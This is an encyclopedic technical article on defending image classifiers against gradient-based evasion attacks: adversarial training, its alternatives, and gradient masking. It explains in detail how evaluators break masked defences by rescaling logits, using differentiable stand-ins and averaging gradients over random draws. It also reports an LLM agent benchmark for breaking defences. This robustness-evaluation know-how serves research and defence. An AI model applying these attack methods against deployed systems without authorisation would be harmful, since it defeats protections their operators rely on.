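# Defences against gradient-based evasion attacks other than adversarial training

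## Evasion attacks, adversarial training and what counts as an alternative

An evasion attack changes an input at test time to make a trained machine-learning model misclassify it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the change can be too small for a person to see. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker finds the change using the model's gradients, which measure how quickly the model's error changes as each pixel gets brighter or darker. The altered input is called an adversarial example.

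The usual defence is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples throughout training and fits the model to them. Alternatives include removing samples from the training set, penalising the model for being sensitive to its input, using a different architecture, and cleaning, randomising or rejecting inputs before the model produces an output.

Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, distinguish evasion from poisoning by the stage at which the attacker has influence. A poisoning attack corrupts the training samples, while an evasion attack leaves the training data and the model untouched and alters only the inputs to the finished model. The two are easy to confuse when a defence against evasion deletes training samples. Such a defence removes data that no attacker has tampered with, rather than samples an attacker planted,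 and the defender hopes that a model trained without that data will be harder to fool.

Any claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and which changes the attacker may make. Gradient-based attacks usually assume a white-box attacker, who has the architecture and all the weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs to the model and read its outputs, but can compute adversarial examples on a substitute model and try them on the real one.

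The allowed changes usually form a ball around the original image. The ball's radius, $\varepsilon$, is called the perturbation budget, and its shape depends on the norm. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an $L_\infty$ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel, each by at most $\varepsilon$. The $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, $L_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes, and $L_0$ is the number of altered pixels. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, one step on the usual 256-level scale is 1/255. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, the standard budgets are 8/255 in $L_\infty$ and 0.5 in $L_2$. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the standard $L_\infty$ budget is 4/255. These norms only crudely approximate what people notice, and researchers use them mostly because nobody has a good formula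 for it.

### Computing the perturbation

Let $F_\theta$ be a classifier with weights $\theta$, $x$ an image, $y$ its correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ the training loss. The attacker wants

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(F_\theta(x+\delta), y).$$

The attacker uses the same backpropagation code as training, but holds the weights fixed and moves the image up the gradient of the loss instead of moving the weights down it.

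The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, does this in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(F_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

Every pixel changes by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the image, no other change within the $L_\infty$ budget could raise it more.

A linear model shows why a classifier can tolerate visible noise but fail on a change too small to see. Suppose the score for the correct class is $w \cdot x$. The attacker lowers each pixel value whose weight is positive and raises each one whose weight is negative, both by $\varepsilon$, which reduces the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, each value contributes only about 0.0003, but the score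 falls by about 0.96. If the same-sized changes have random signs, their contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.017, some 55 times less.

In the same example, the largest possible fall under an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 is 0.5 times the Euclidean length of $w$, or about 0.28. The two standard CIFAR-10 settings, which use different norms, are therefore not equally hard, and robust accuracy under one is weak evidence of robust accuracy under the other.

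Deep networks are only roughly linear, and only close to the starting image, so a single large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(F_\theta(x^t), y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection back into the budget. For $L_\infty$, the projection clips any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit, and any value below 0 or above 1 back into range. Attackers usually start from a random point inside the ball and may restart several times, because the loss surface has many local peaks.

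### AutoAttack, adaptive attacks and three kinds of accuracy

An evaluator who is careless, or who hopes the defence will hold, can choose PGD's settings badly. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, uses fixed settings. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it.

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and climbs the usual cross-entropy loss.
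- APGD-DLR climbs a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. This loss divides the gap between the correct class's score and the best wrong score by the spread among the top scores, so multiplying every score by 100 leaves it unchanged. Under cross-entropy the same multiplication can shrink the gradient to zero and stall the attack.
- FAB-T, as *LipShiFT* (2025) describes it, minimises the size of the perturbation.
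- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help, using only the model's outputs.

Evaluators include Square Attack to catch gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples, but it misses some cases. A fixed set of attacks cannot cover every defence, so evaluators also want an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the particular defence and computed against the defended model.

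RobustBench collects robust image classifiers and tests them under AutoAttack. One entry on its public leaderboard adds an operator called MeanSparse to an already robust network. The operator suppresses small variations of the internal features around their mean. The model's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was 75.28%, which would have been the record. Evaluators then ran APGD, replacing the operator with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and the accuracy fell to 73.10%, below that of the leading model.

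A more serious case on the same leaderboard is a network with an added block based on differential equations. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but the score fell to 64.20% when evaluators also tried adversarial examples computed on the network it was built from. RobustBench lists 66.56% for that network without the block, so on this evidence the block added no robustness.

Reports of defences use three measures of accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It can only overestimate the true worst-case accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where the tested one failed. Certified accuracy is the share for which a proof shows that no change within the budget alters the correct prediction, so it can only underestimate worst-case accuracy.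 RobustBench lists one small network with 44.73% clean accuracy and, at a budget of 8/255, 32.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24% certified accuracy. The network's true worst-case accuracy must lie between the last two figures. Most entries have no certificate, so there is no proven limit on how far below the reported robust accuracy their true worst-case accuracy could be.

### Adversarial training and how well it works

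Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the training objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(F_\theta(x+\delta), y) \Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack described above, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the inputs it finds. Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in 2017. They approximate the inner problem with PGD because nobody can solve it exactly for a deep network.

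In each step of adversarial training, the program draws a batch of labelled images and starts each one at a point within its perturbation budget. It runs the batch through the current network, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel a small step and clips the result. It repeats this several times. Then it holds the perturbed images fixed, runs them through the network with their original labels, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and updates the weights. Because the update changes the network, the next step has to make new perturbed images. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, count eight forward and backward passes per step for Madry's CIFAR-10 model, seven for the attack and one for the update, whereas standard training needs one.

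In a linear model with labels $y = \pm 1$ and a loss that depends on the margin $y\,(w \cdot x)$, the attacker's best move always lowers the margin by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. The defender can subtract that amount from the margin inside the loss and train as usual, which gives the same result as adversarial training without running an attack. There is no such formula for deep networks, but several of the alternatives approximate the worst case with a penalty or compute an upper bound on it.

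A standard network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy but 0.0% robust accuracy against perturbations of 8/255. Madry's 2018 model reaches 44.04% robust accuracy. In April 2026 the leading entry had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. It is a large convolutional network trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the real ones. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June.

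Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They give 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% clean accuracy for a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and relates them to one another. They trained it adversarially for 10,000 epochs with 50 million images from a generative model. They ran AutoAttack themselves, and the model was not on the leaderboard in April 2026, so 73.71% is the safer target for an alternative to meet.

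The best ImageNet result comes from scaling up the model and its training data. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) adversarially trained a one-billion-parameter network on about a billion web images and reports 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, measured on 5,000 validation images. The top ImageNet entry on RobustBench has 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% clean accuracy, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). That entry also uses the MeanSparse operator, so an adaptive attack might lower its robust accuracy, as one did on CIFAR-10.

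### Why anyone wants something else

The first complaint about adversarial training is how much compute it takes. Wang and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times the compute needed to train an ordinary model, and developers must repeat the training whenever they change the architecture or data.

Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared the models on RobustBench with ordinary models of the same architecture. Where an exact match existed, the robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, 14.0 points less on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 8.5 points less on ImageNet. These averages include many old models, so they overstate the current gap on CIFAR-10, where the leading robust model is only 1.1 points behind the standard network on the same leaderboard. But that comparison understates the loss, since the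 leader is a far larger network with far more data. The gap clearly remains on the harder datasets. Bunzel puts even the ten most robust CIFAR-100 models about 21 points below the best ordinary model.

Some of this loss may be avoidable within adversarial training. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied training images so close to the decision boundary that an attack with a tenth of the normal budget could change their predicted class. Weakening the attack on these images during training hardly changed the final robustness of a small CIFAR-10 network, and a suitable reduction improved its clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the remaining images seriously reduced robustness. Training samples therefore do not all contribute equally, which is also the premise of defences that delete some of them.

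The last complaint is that the model learns to resist the attack it trained against. The inner maximisation produces perturbations of one norm, at one budget, by one search method, and the objective includes no other kind of change. Robustness can partly carry over to other attacks, as it did when the billion-parameter model trained only on $L_\infty$ attacks also set records against $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks. The evidence for this is empirical, though, and the training objective does not guarantee it.

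### Where the boundary lies

A defence counts as an alternative if its training generates no adversarial examples. Training on images with random noise therefore counts, since the noise isn't optimised against the model. Training that minimises a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss also counts, because computing the bound doesn't require finding an adversarial example. The many variants of adversarial training that use an attack that needs less computation, a different loss or better data do not count.

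The rule has to apply to everything that went into the finished system, and the borderline cases show why. Vaishnavi and colleagues first train a teacher network adversarially. They then train a student on clean images only, with a loss that combines the usual classification error with the distance between the two networks' internal representations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \big[ \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{CE}(S_\theta(x), y) + \mathcal{L}_R(g_S(x), g_T(x)) \big].$$

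Here $S_\theta$ is the student, $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ its classification loss, $g_S$ and $g_T$ the outputs of the student's and teacher's second-to-last layers, $\mathcal{L}_R$ the distance between those outputs, and $\lambda$ a weighting. Training the student does not require generating adversarial examples. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it was about 18 times faster than adversarial training, but accuracy was about 6% lower on natural images and 12% lower on adversarial ones. The method is useful for training several robust models from one adversarially trained teacher, but it cannot replace adversarial training because the student's robustness is copied from that teacher.

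Ilyas and colleagues built a "robust dataset" by using an adversarially trained network to rewrite the training images, keeping the features that network relied on and discarding the rest. They then trained new networks on the rewritten images in the ordinary way. In tests by Vaishnavi and colleagues, a network trained like this kept 21.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, compared with 0% for the same network trained on the original images. At a budget of 1.0, its accuracy fell to 2.3%. Training data alone can evidently make a model somewhat more robust, which is encouraging for attempts to gain robustness by selecting samples. But the effect is small, and choosing which features to keep required an adversarially trained model.

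Add-ons such as MeanSparse are applied to adversarially trained networks, so only the difference they make counts as theirs. The same goes for data filtering when the filtered set is then used for adversarial training. RobustBench lists a filtering method of this kind at 58.09%, which doesn't show what filtering would achieve alone. Some sensitivity penalties also come close to adversarial training, because they measure how the loss curves by evaluating it at a point slightly displaced along the gradient, which is very nearly an FGSM example. They still count as alternatives if they use that point only to estimate a slope or a curvature. A penalty that searches the whole budget for the worst point doesn't count, because that search is the inner loop of adversarial training.

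What remains can be sorted by the place where the defence acts.

| Where it acts | What the defender changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which samples the model learns from | Dropping outliers and samples the model learns late; dropping samples that an influence function (an estimate of the effect of removing one sample, made without retraining) links to adversarial error |
| Objective | The quantity that training minimises | Penalties on the gradient or curvature of the loss; minimising a bound on the worst-case loss |
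| Architecture | The layers, and the weights from which training starts | Layers that limit how far the output can move; other activation functions; large-scale pretraining |
| Input | The image, before it reaches the classifier | Denoising or regenerating the image; averaging predictions over many noisy copies |
| Decision to answer | Whether the system returns a label at all | Detectors that reject suspicious inputs |

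Hiding the gradient has no row of its own because defences in any row can do it, whether or not the designer intended it. Some defences belong in two rows. For example, averaging over noisy copies of an image acts on the input, but it works poorly unless the classifier has also trained on noisy images.

The classes have very different records against attack. eCampusOntario's *Mitigating Evasion Attack*, a textbook page based on a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists three approaches that have held up: adversarial training, randomized smoothing (the averaging over noise) and formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically. The last two are alternatives to adversarial training, and both come with proofs. The list includes no detectors and no defences that select training samples.

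Many of the other defences are hard to compare with adversarial training because they cannot enter the main leaderboard, RobustBench. It accepts only models that have usable gradients and that classify an image without randomness or an optimisation loop, on the grounds that defences outside these limits often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. These restrictions exclude most purification defences and every defence that adds noise at test time. Papers proposing the excluded defences report their own evaluations, often using a version of AutoAttack that averages the gradient over repeated random draws. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which claims robustness for a network based on oscillating units, uses that version with 20 draws. A figure obtained this way deserves less confidence than the leaderboard's 73.71% until someone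 has tested the defence with an adaptive attack built for it.

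## Defences that only hide the gradient

Gradient masking raises a defence's measured robust accuracy without making the model harder to fool. A gradient-based attack fails if the gradient is zero, random or pointing the wrong way, but the adversarial examples still exist. If brightening certain pixels by 4/255 changed the model's label from "cat" to "dog" before the defence was added, and the defence doesn't change how the model classifies images, the same perturbation will still work. An attacker can find that perturbation by random search, by computing it on a similar model, or by repairing the gradient.

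Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish three forms that follow from a defence's design.

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. The defence may contain a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values, or its arithmetic may be numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that use random numbers at test time. The attacker computes a gradient for one random draw, and the defence classifies the image with another.
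- Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations, often because the defence repeatedly feeds a network's output back in as input. The derivative is then a product of many factors, which can shrink to almost nothing or grow too large to use.

Masking can also occur in a network with none of these features. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in fully differentiable models with a convolutional front end and a skip connection. Masking also varies in degree, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes metrics for it that don't require building an attack for each network.

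### A worked example

Suppose a two-class classifier scores the correct class 5 higher than the wrong one. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities, and gives the wrong class $1/(1+e^{5})$, or about 0.0067. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, which is about $(-0.0067,\ 0.0067)$. These values are small, but FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so they work normally.

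Multiplying both logits by 100 increases the gap to 500 and reduces the wrong class's probability to about $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero for the wrong class and one for the correct class. The gradient with respect to the logits is then $(0, 0)$. Backpropagation multiplies it by the derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels, so every pixel's gradient is exactly zero. FGSM returns the original image, and PGD stays at its starting point.

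Multiplying the logits by 100 changes no decisions, because the larger of two logits is still larger afterwards. Clean accuracy and the set of adversarial examples also stay the same, but measured robust accuracy goes up. The increase may be too small to look suspicious, since the gradient does not vanish where the original gap between the logits is below about 1. PGD would still break the images closest to the decision boundary, and the rest would look robust. An attacker who knows about the multiplication can divide the logits by 100, or use a loss that ignores their scale, such as the DLR loss in AutoAttack's APGD-DLR.

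Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2016. They trained a network with its logits divided by a large constant, called the temperature, before the softmax, then trained a second network to reproduce the first one's output probabilities at the same temperature. They removed the division when they used the second network. That network had learned logits large enough to give confident answers after the division, so without the division the softmax saturates, which hides the gradient. Carlini and Wagner refuted the defence the same year. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), dividing the logits by a large constant is enough to break it.

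Rescaling the logits is not always enough to break a defence. Tramèr and colleagues studied a network trained with a new loss, whose largest logit was typically near 0 while the others were near −200. Dividing the logits lowered its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 24% to 18%. The network assigned each image to the class whose fixed point was nearest to the image's internal features. When the attackers dropped the softmax and pushed those features directly towards the point for a wrong class, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

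### Repairing the gradient

For a step that has no useful derivative, an evaluator can use a differentiable stand-in. Let $g$ be the step, such as JPEG compression, and $f$ the classifier behind it. The evaluator runs the image forward through the real $g$, but on the backward pass uses the derivative of a smooth function that approximates $g$. Cleaning steps usually return something close to their input, so the stand-in can simply be the identity function:

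$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(\hat{x})}.$$

Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps than usual. The real $g$ has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues replaced it in both passes, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and failed completely against another.

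For a defence that uses random numbers, the evaluator averages the gradient over many draws. If $f(x; r)$ is the classifier's output for image $x$ under random draw $r$, the attack follows

$$\frac{\nabla_x f(x; r_1) + \dots + \nabla_x f(x; r_n)}{n}.$$

Averaging the gradient over many random draws tends to cancel the effects of individual draws, leaving a direction that works on average. This technique is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Ten draws were enough against a defence that randomly switches off neurons, while attacks on other defences have needed about a hundred.

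The attacker can also replace a very long computation with a stand-in, or rewrite the problem in terms of other variables for which the gradient behaves normally. Against some defences, the attacker needs more than one repair. For example, purification with a diffusion model combines a long computation with randomness.

### Nine defences, then thirteen

Athalye and colleagues tested these repairs on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, under the threat models the defenders had chosen. The two defences whose claims held up were both forms of adversarial training.

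One of the six was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the encoding alone, and 80% when they added adversarial training. The stand-in attack cut these to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50% in the same tests, so adding the encoding made the model less robust. The designers had generated their training examples with an attack that the encoding weakened, so the model never learned to resist a stronger one.

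Random resizing and padding of the image also failed. Its designers had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over those choices and reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 32.8% to 0.0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet when they attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been tested this way, they reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below the reported figure. Several, but not all, of the thirteen failed because of gradient masking.

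One defence was designed to mask its gradients. It kept only the $k$ largest values in each layer and set the others to zero, so a tiny change in the image could alter which values survived. The loss was flat in small patches with jumps between them, and the gradient at a point reflected only the patch containing it. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly displaced copies of the image, which removed the protection even though the defence itself used no randomness. The same attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from 50.0% to 0.16%.

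Another defence, which combined several networks, masked its gradients by accident. Its code applied exponentials and logarithms that cancel mathematically but lose numerical precision when computed. An attack that removed these operations and used a different loss reduced accuracy to below 20%. Also using restarts and targeting each wrong class separately reduced it to below 5%.

The table gives some of the results from both studies. The datasets and budgets differ, so the rows are not a ranking.

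| Defence | Why the gradient fails | Reported robust accuracy | After re-evaluation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Pixels become discrete codes | 50% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Filling in dropped pixels, or rebuilding the image from clean patches | No derivative, and random | Over 60% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | 32.8% | 0.0% | Athalye and colleagues |
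| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards what a generative model finds likely | Very long computation | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Keeping the $k$ largest values, without adversarial training | Jumps in the loss | 13.1% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | Unstable arithmetic | 57% | Under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for these attacks. They thought the problem was how people evaluated defences, since the tools to do it properly already existed. They also concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences.

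### Target Training

Target Training leaves the gradient intact and leads the attack to an extra label that still stands for the correct class. In *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail*, Lindqvist (2020) doubles the number of classes, so a ten-class network gets twenty outputs. Every training image appears twice, once with its original label, such as "cat", and once with a twin label that also stands for cat. The network can't tell identical images apart, so it splits its probability between the two labels, often close to evenly. To classify an image, the system adds the two outputs for each real class.

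Some untargeted attacks look for the smallest change that moves an input to any class other than the current one. Since "cat" and its twin are nearly tied, a tiny change puts the twin ahead. The attack stops there, but the model adds the two outputs together, so its prediction is still "cat".

The results look excellent against attacks that search for the smallest perturbation. Lindqvist reports 86.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the Carlini–Wagner $L_2$ attack and 86.6% under DeepFool, while an ordinary network of the same design had 84.3% accuracy on clean images. The method uses no adversarial examples in training for these two attacks, but it does for PGD and FGSM.

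The defence works only if the attacker accepts the twin class as a success, and nothing forces an attacker to do so. An attacker who knows how the system works can first add up each pair of outputs and then attack the sums, which are differentiable. The 2020 paper's threat model also excludes targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong class, and attacks that use no gradients.

The follow-up paper, *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (Lindqvist, 2021), builds the addition into the network as a final layer. PGD on this complete network reduced accuracy to 7.1%, compared with 10.9% for an undefended network, even though the defended network had trained on PGD examples. The $L_\infty$ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 21.3%, also slightly below the undefended network.

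The same paper describes an adaptive attack that removes the final layer, computes the adversarial examples, and tests them on the complete network. Accuracy under this attack was 76.3% for PGD and 84.2% for Carlini–Wagner $L_\infty$. This is the weaker test, because removing the layer brings back the twin classes as decoys. Accuracy under DeepFool was 86.6% with or without the layer, which may mean the attack software was using the twenty outputs both times.

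Even the 7.1% is probably too high, because the PGD attack took only seven steps and always started from the original image. Under the same attack, a small adversarially trained network kept 76.2% accuracy, more than the best model on RobustBench keeps under AutoAttack.

### Re-evaluations since 2024

Defences of this kind are still appearing. "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", a 2024 defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and feeds them to a network with classifiers attached to several of its layers. A rule called CrossMax combines the classifiers' scores by rescaling them and then taking, for each class, the third-highest across the layers rather than the average.

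There were reasons to take this defence seriously. It had about 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and needed no adversarial training. When an attacker started from a blank image and changed it to make the model classify it as "cat", cat-like features appeared. This also happens with robust models, so it suggested that the gradients were sound.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first tested the original attack on a version of the network whose last layer they had retrained so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real model were weak evidence of robustness.

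They then strengthened the attack in stages, on 100 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255. AutoAttack left 61.8% accuracy, and plain PGD with 500 steps left 54.0%. Replacing CrossMax with an average while computing the perturbation, then testing it on the real model, reduced accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over random draws reduced it to 27.5%, and using more steps, more draws and a different loss reduced it to 11.3%. Taking the better of this attack and a second one for each image left 10.9%. On CIFAR-100, the defence's accuracy fell from 47.9% to 13.6%. With so few images, these figures could be off by several points, but the drops are much larger than that.

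Zhang and colleagues also found that more random draws kept helping the attack up to about 100 draws, five times as many as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* used to evaluate the oscillating-unit network.

Attackers also make mistakes. An earlier version of the same report overstated the break because of a bug that Fort found. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the perturbation budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the perturbations could be up to ten times too large. For the corrected PGD attack, the evaluators saved the finished images to disk and checked them with a separate script.

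Randomness alone may protect very little. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* also tested systems that pick one of several networks at random for each image. When the networks shared an architecture and had trained only on clean images, plain PGD without any averaging found perturbations that fooled all of them. Systems of more varied networks could defeat plain PGD.

Breaking each defence takes expert work, so it would help if language models could do it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to test this. The model receives a defence's paper and code, and has to produce adversarial examples that defeat the defence. The researchers searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code, and managed to run 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 simplified versions that Google had written as exercises.

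One agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real code. The agent that did best on the real code succeeded on 21% of it and on 54% of the exercises. Adding a published attack on the defence to the prompt made no significant difference. These results fit the view that adaptive attacks are hard to automate, but they date from March 2025 and probably understate what current models can do. A successful attack on the benchmark also doesn't prove that a defence is ineffective, because Carlini and colleagues may have run some of the defences with poor settings.

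In May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still described the field as a persistent cycle of new defences and adaptive attacks that break them.

### Warning signs

The absence of all five signs of gradient masking listed by Athalye and colleagues does not prove that a defence is sound, although defenders began to treat it as proof. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied a defence that adds trainable noise inside an adversarially trained network and shows none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255, one version raised accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws, accuracy dropped to 44.5%, lower than without the noise.

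The first five signs below are the original ones. The others come from the later cases.

- A gradient-free or black-box attack beats a white-box gradient attack. Adversarial examples from another model reduced adversarially trained thermometer encoding to 67%, while its designers' own white-box attack left 80%.
- A one-step attack beats an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative attack is getting stuck.
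- An unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that an iterative attack using the cross-entropy loss left a 20-layer network with 16% accuracy at a budget of 255/255, which allows any image at all.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 points or more.
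- A much larger budget hardly increases the attack's success.
- More steps leave accuracy unchanged or raise it. Under the Carlini–Wagner $L_2$ attack, Target Training's accuracy rose from 85.6% at 1,000 steps to 86.2% at 100,000.
- Dividing the logits by a constant makes the attack stronger.
- Averaging the gradient over random draws, or over slightly displaced copies of the image, makes the attack much stronger.
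- The attack fails on a modified copy of the model that is certain to have adversarial examples within the budget.

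## Removing outliers and hard samples from the training set

Large image datasets contain odd examples, such as a cat photographed from behind, a handwritten 4 that could be a 9, or a picture with the wrong label. A large network can fit these images, but it may have to bend its decision boundary around them, which can bring the boundary close to ordinary images of another class. Some researchers therefore delete the odd images before training. They expect a straighter boundary that lies further from typical inputs, so that an attacker has to change an input more to get it misclassified.

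Suppose a single number describes each image, with cats between 0 and 1 and dogs between 3 and 4. A boundary at 2 is at least 1 away from every image. Now someone mislabels a dog at 3.5 as a cat. A flexible network may fit the error by treating everything between 3.4 and 3.6 as a cat. A correctly labelled dog at 3.3 used to be 1.3 from the nearest boundary but is now only 0.1 away from one. Deleting the mislabelled image restores the original distance.

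However, the linear classifier described earlier is easy to fool even though its boundary is straight, so a straight boundary is not enough to make a classifier robust. Deleting samples can remove only the vulnerability that those samples cause, and measuring their share of the total requires experiments.

This defence deletes genuine samples, not poisoned ones, to raise robust accuracy, whereas most data pruning aims to save training time. In *Less is More*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained a network on only 30% of CIFAR-10, choosing a new subset every 20 epochs to give the best results on attacked validation images. Training was 3.45 times faster, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 49.06% to 41.61%, a loss that may be acceptable when the goal is speed but not when it is defence.

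### Culling outliers from digit datasets

The earlier *Less is More* (Liu, Chen and Chen, 2018) tested the idea on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. It found outliers in two ways.

For MNIST, Liu and colleagues used printed digits as a model of what each digit should look like. They rendered the digits in 340 computer fonts, at three sizes and seven angles, and trained a network on the resulting images. This network classified 88% of the MNIST training images correctly, although its own training data contained no handwriting. They then deleted every handwritten digit for which the network's confidence in the correct label was below a chosen threshold.

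The other method trains a network on the whole dataset, then deletes the images for which the network assigns low confidence to the correct label. It needs no fonts, so it also works for SVHN, where the digits vary too much in colour, angle and lighting for the font-based method.

At their strictest thresholds, both methods remove a large share of the training data. The font method kept 30,618 of the 60,000 MNIST images, and the other method kept 24,678. The second method therefore removed more than half of the images, which is too many to reasonably call outliers.

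Training on these two culled sets raised accuracy against a five-step attack similar to PGD from 53.3% to 82.8% with the font method and to 92.6% with the other. But Liu and colleagues don't give the attack's perturbation budget, and accuracy fell when the attack took more steps. They also didn't compare the culled sets with random subsets of the same size, so some of the gain may come from having less data.

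The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network, is a better test. It succeeded against every network, whether or not the training set had been culled. On MNIST, culling raised the average $L_2$ size of the change by about a fifth to a quarter, from 2.1 to 2.55 with the font method and to 2.63 with the other.

### Comparing the two networks to detect attacks

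Liu and colleagues also used the culled network to detect adversarial examples. They ran each image through both the original network and the culled one, and measured how far the outputs differed using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

Here $P(i)$ and $Q(i)$ are the probabilities that the original and culled networks, respectively, give to class $i$. If the original network gives two digits probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the culled network gives them 0.98 and 0.02, the divergence is about 0.003. If the original gives 0.9 and 0.1, and the culled network gives 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 1.15. On MNIST, the detector rejected any image with a divergence above 0.0068, a threshold that let through 98% of normal images.

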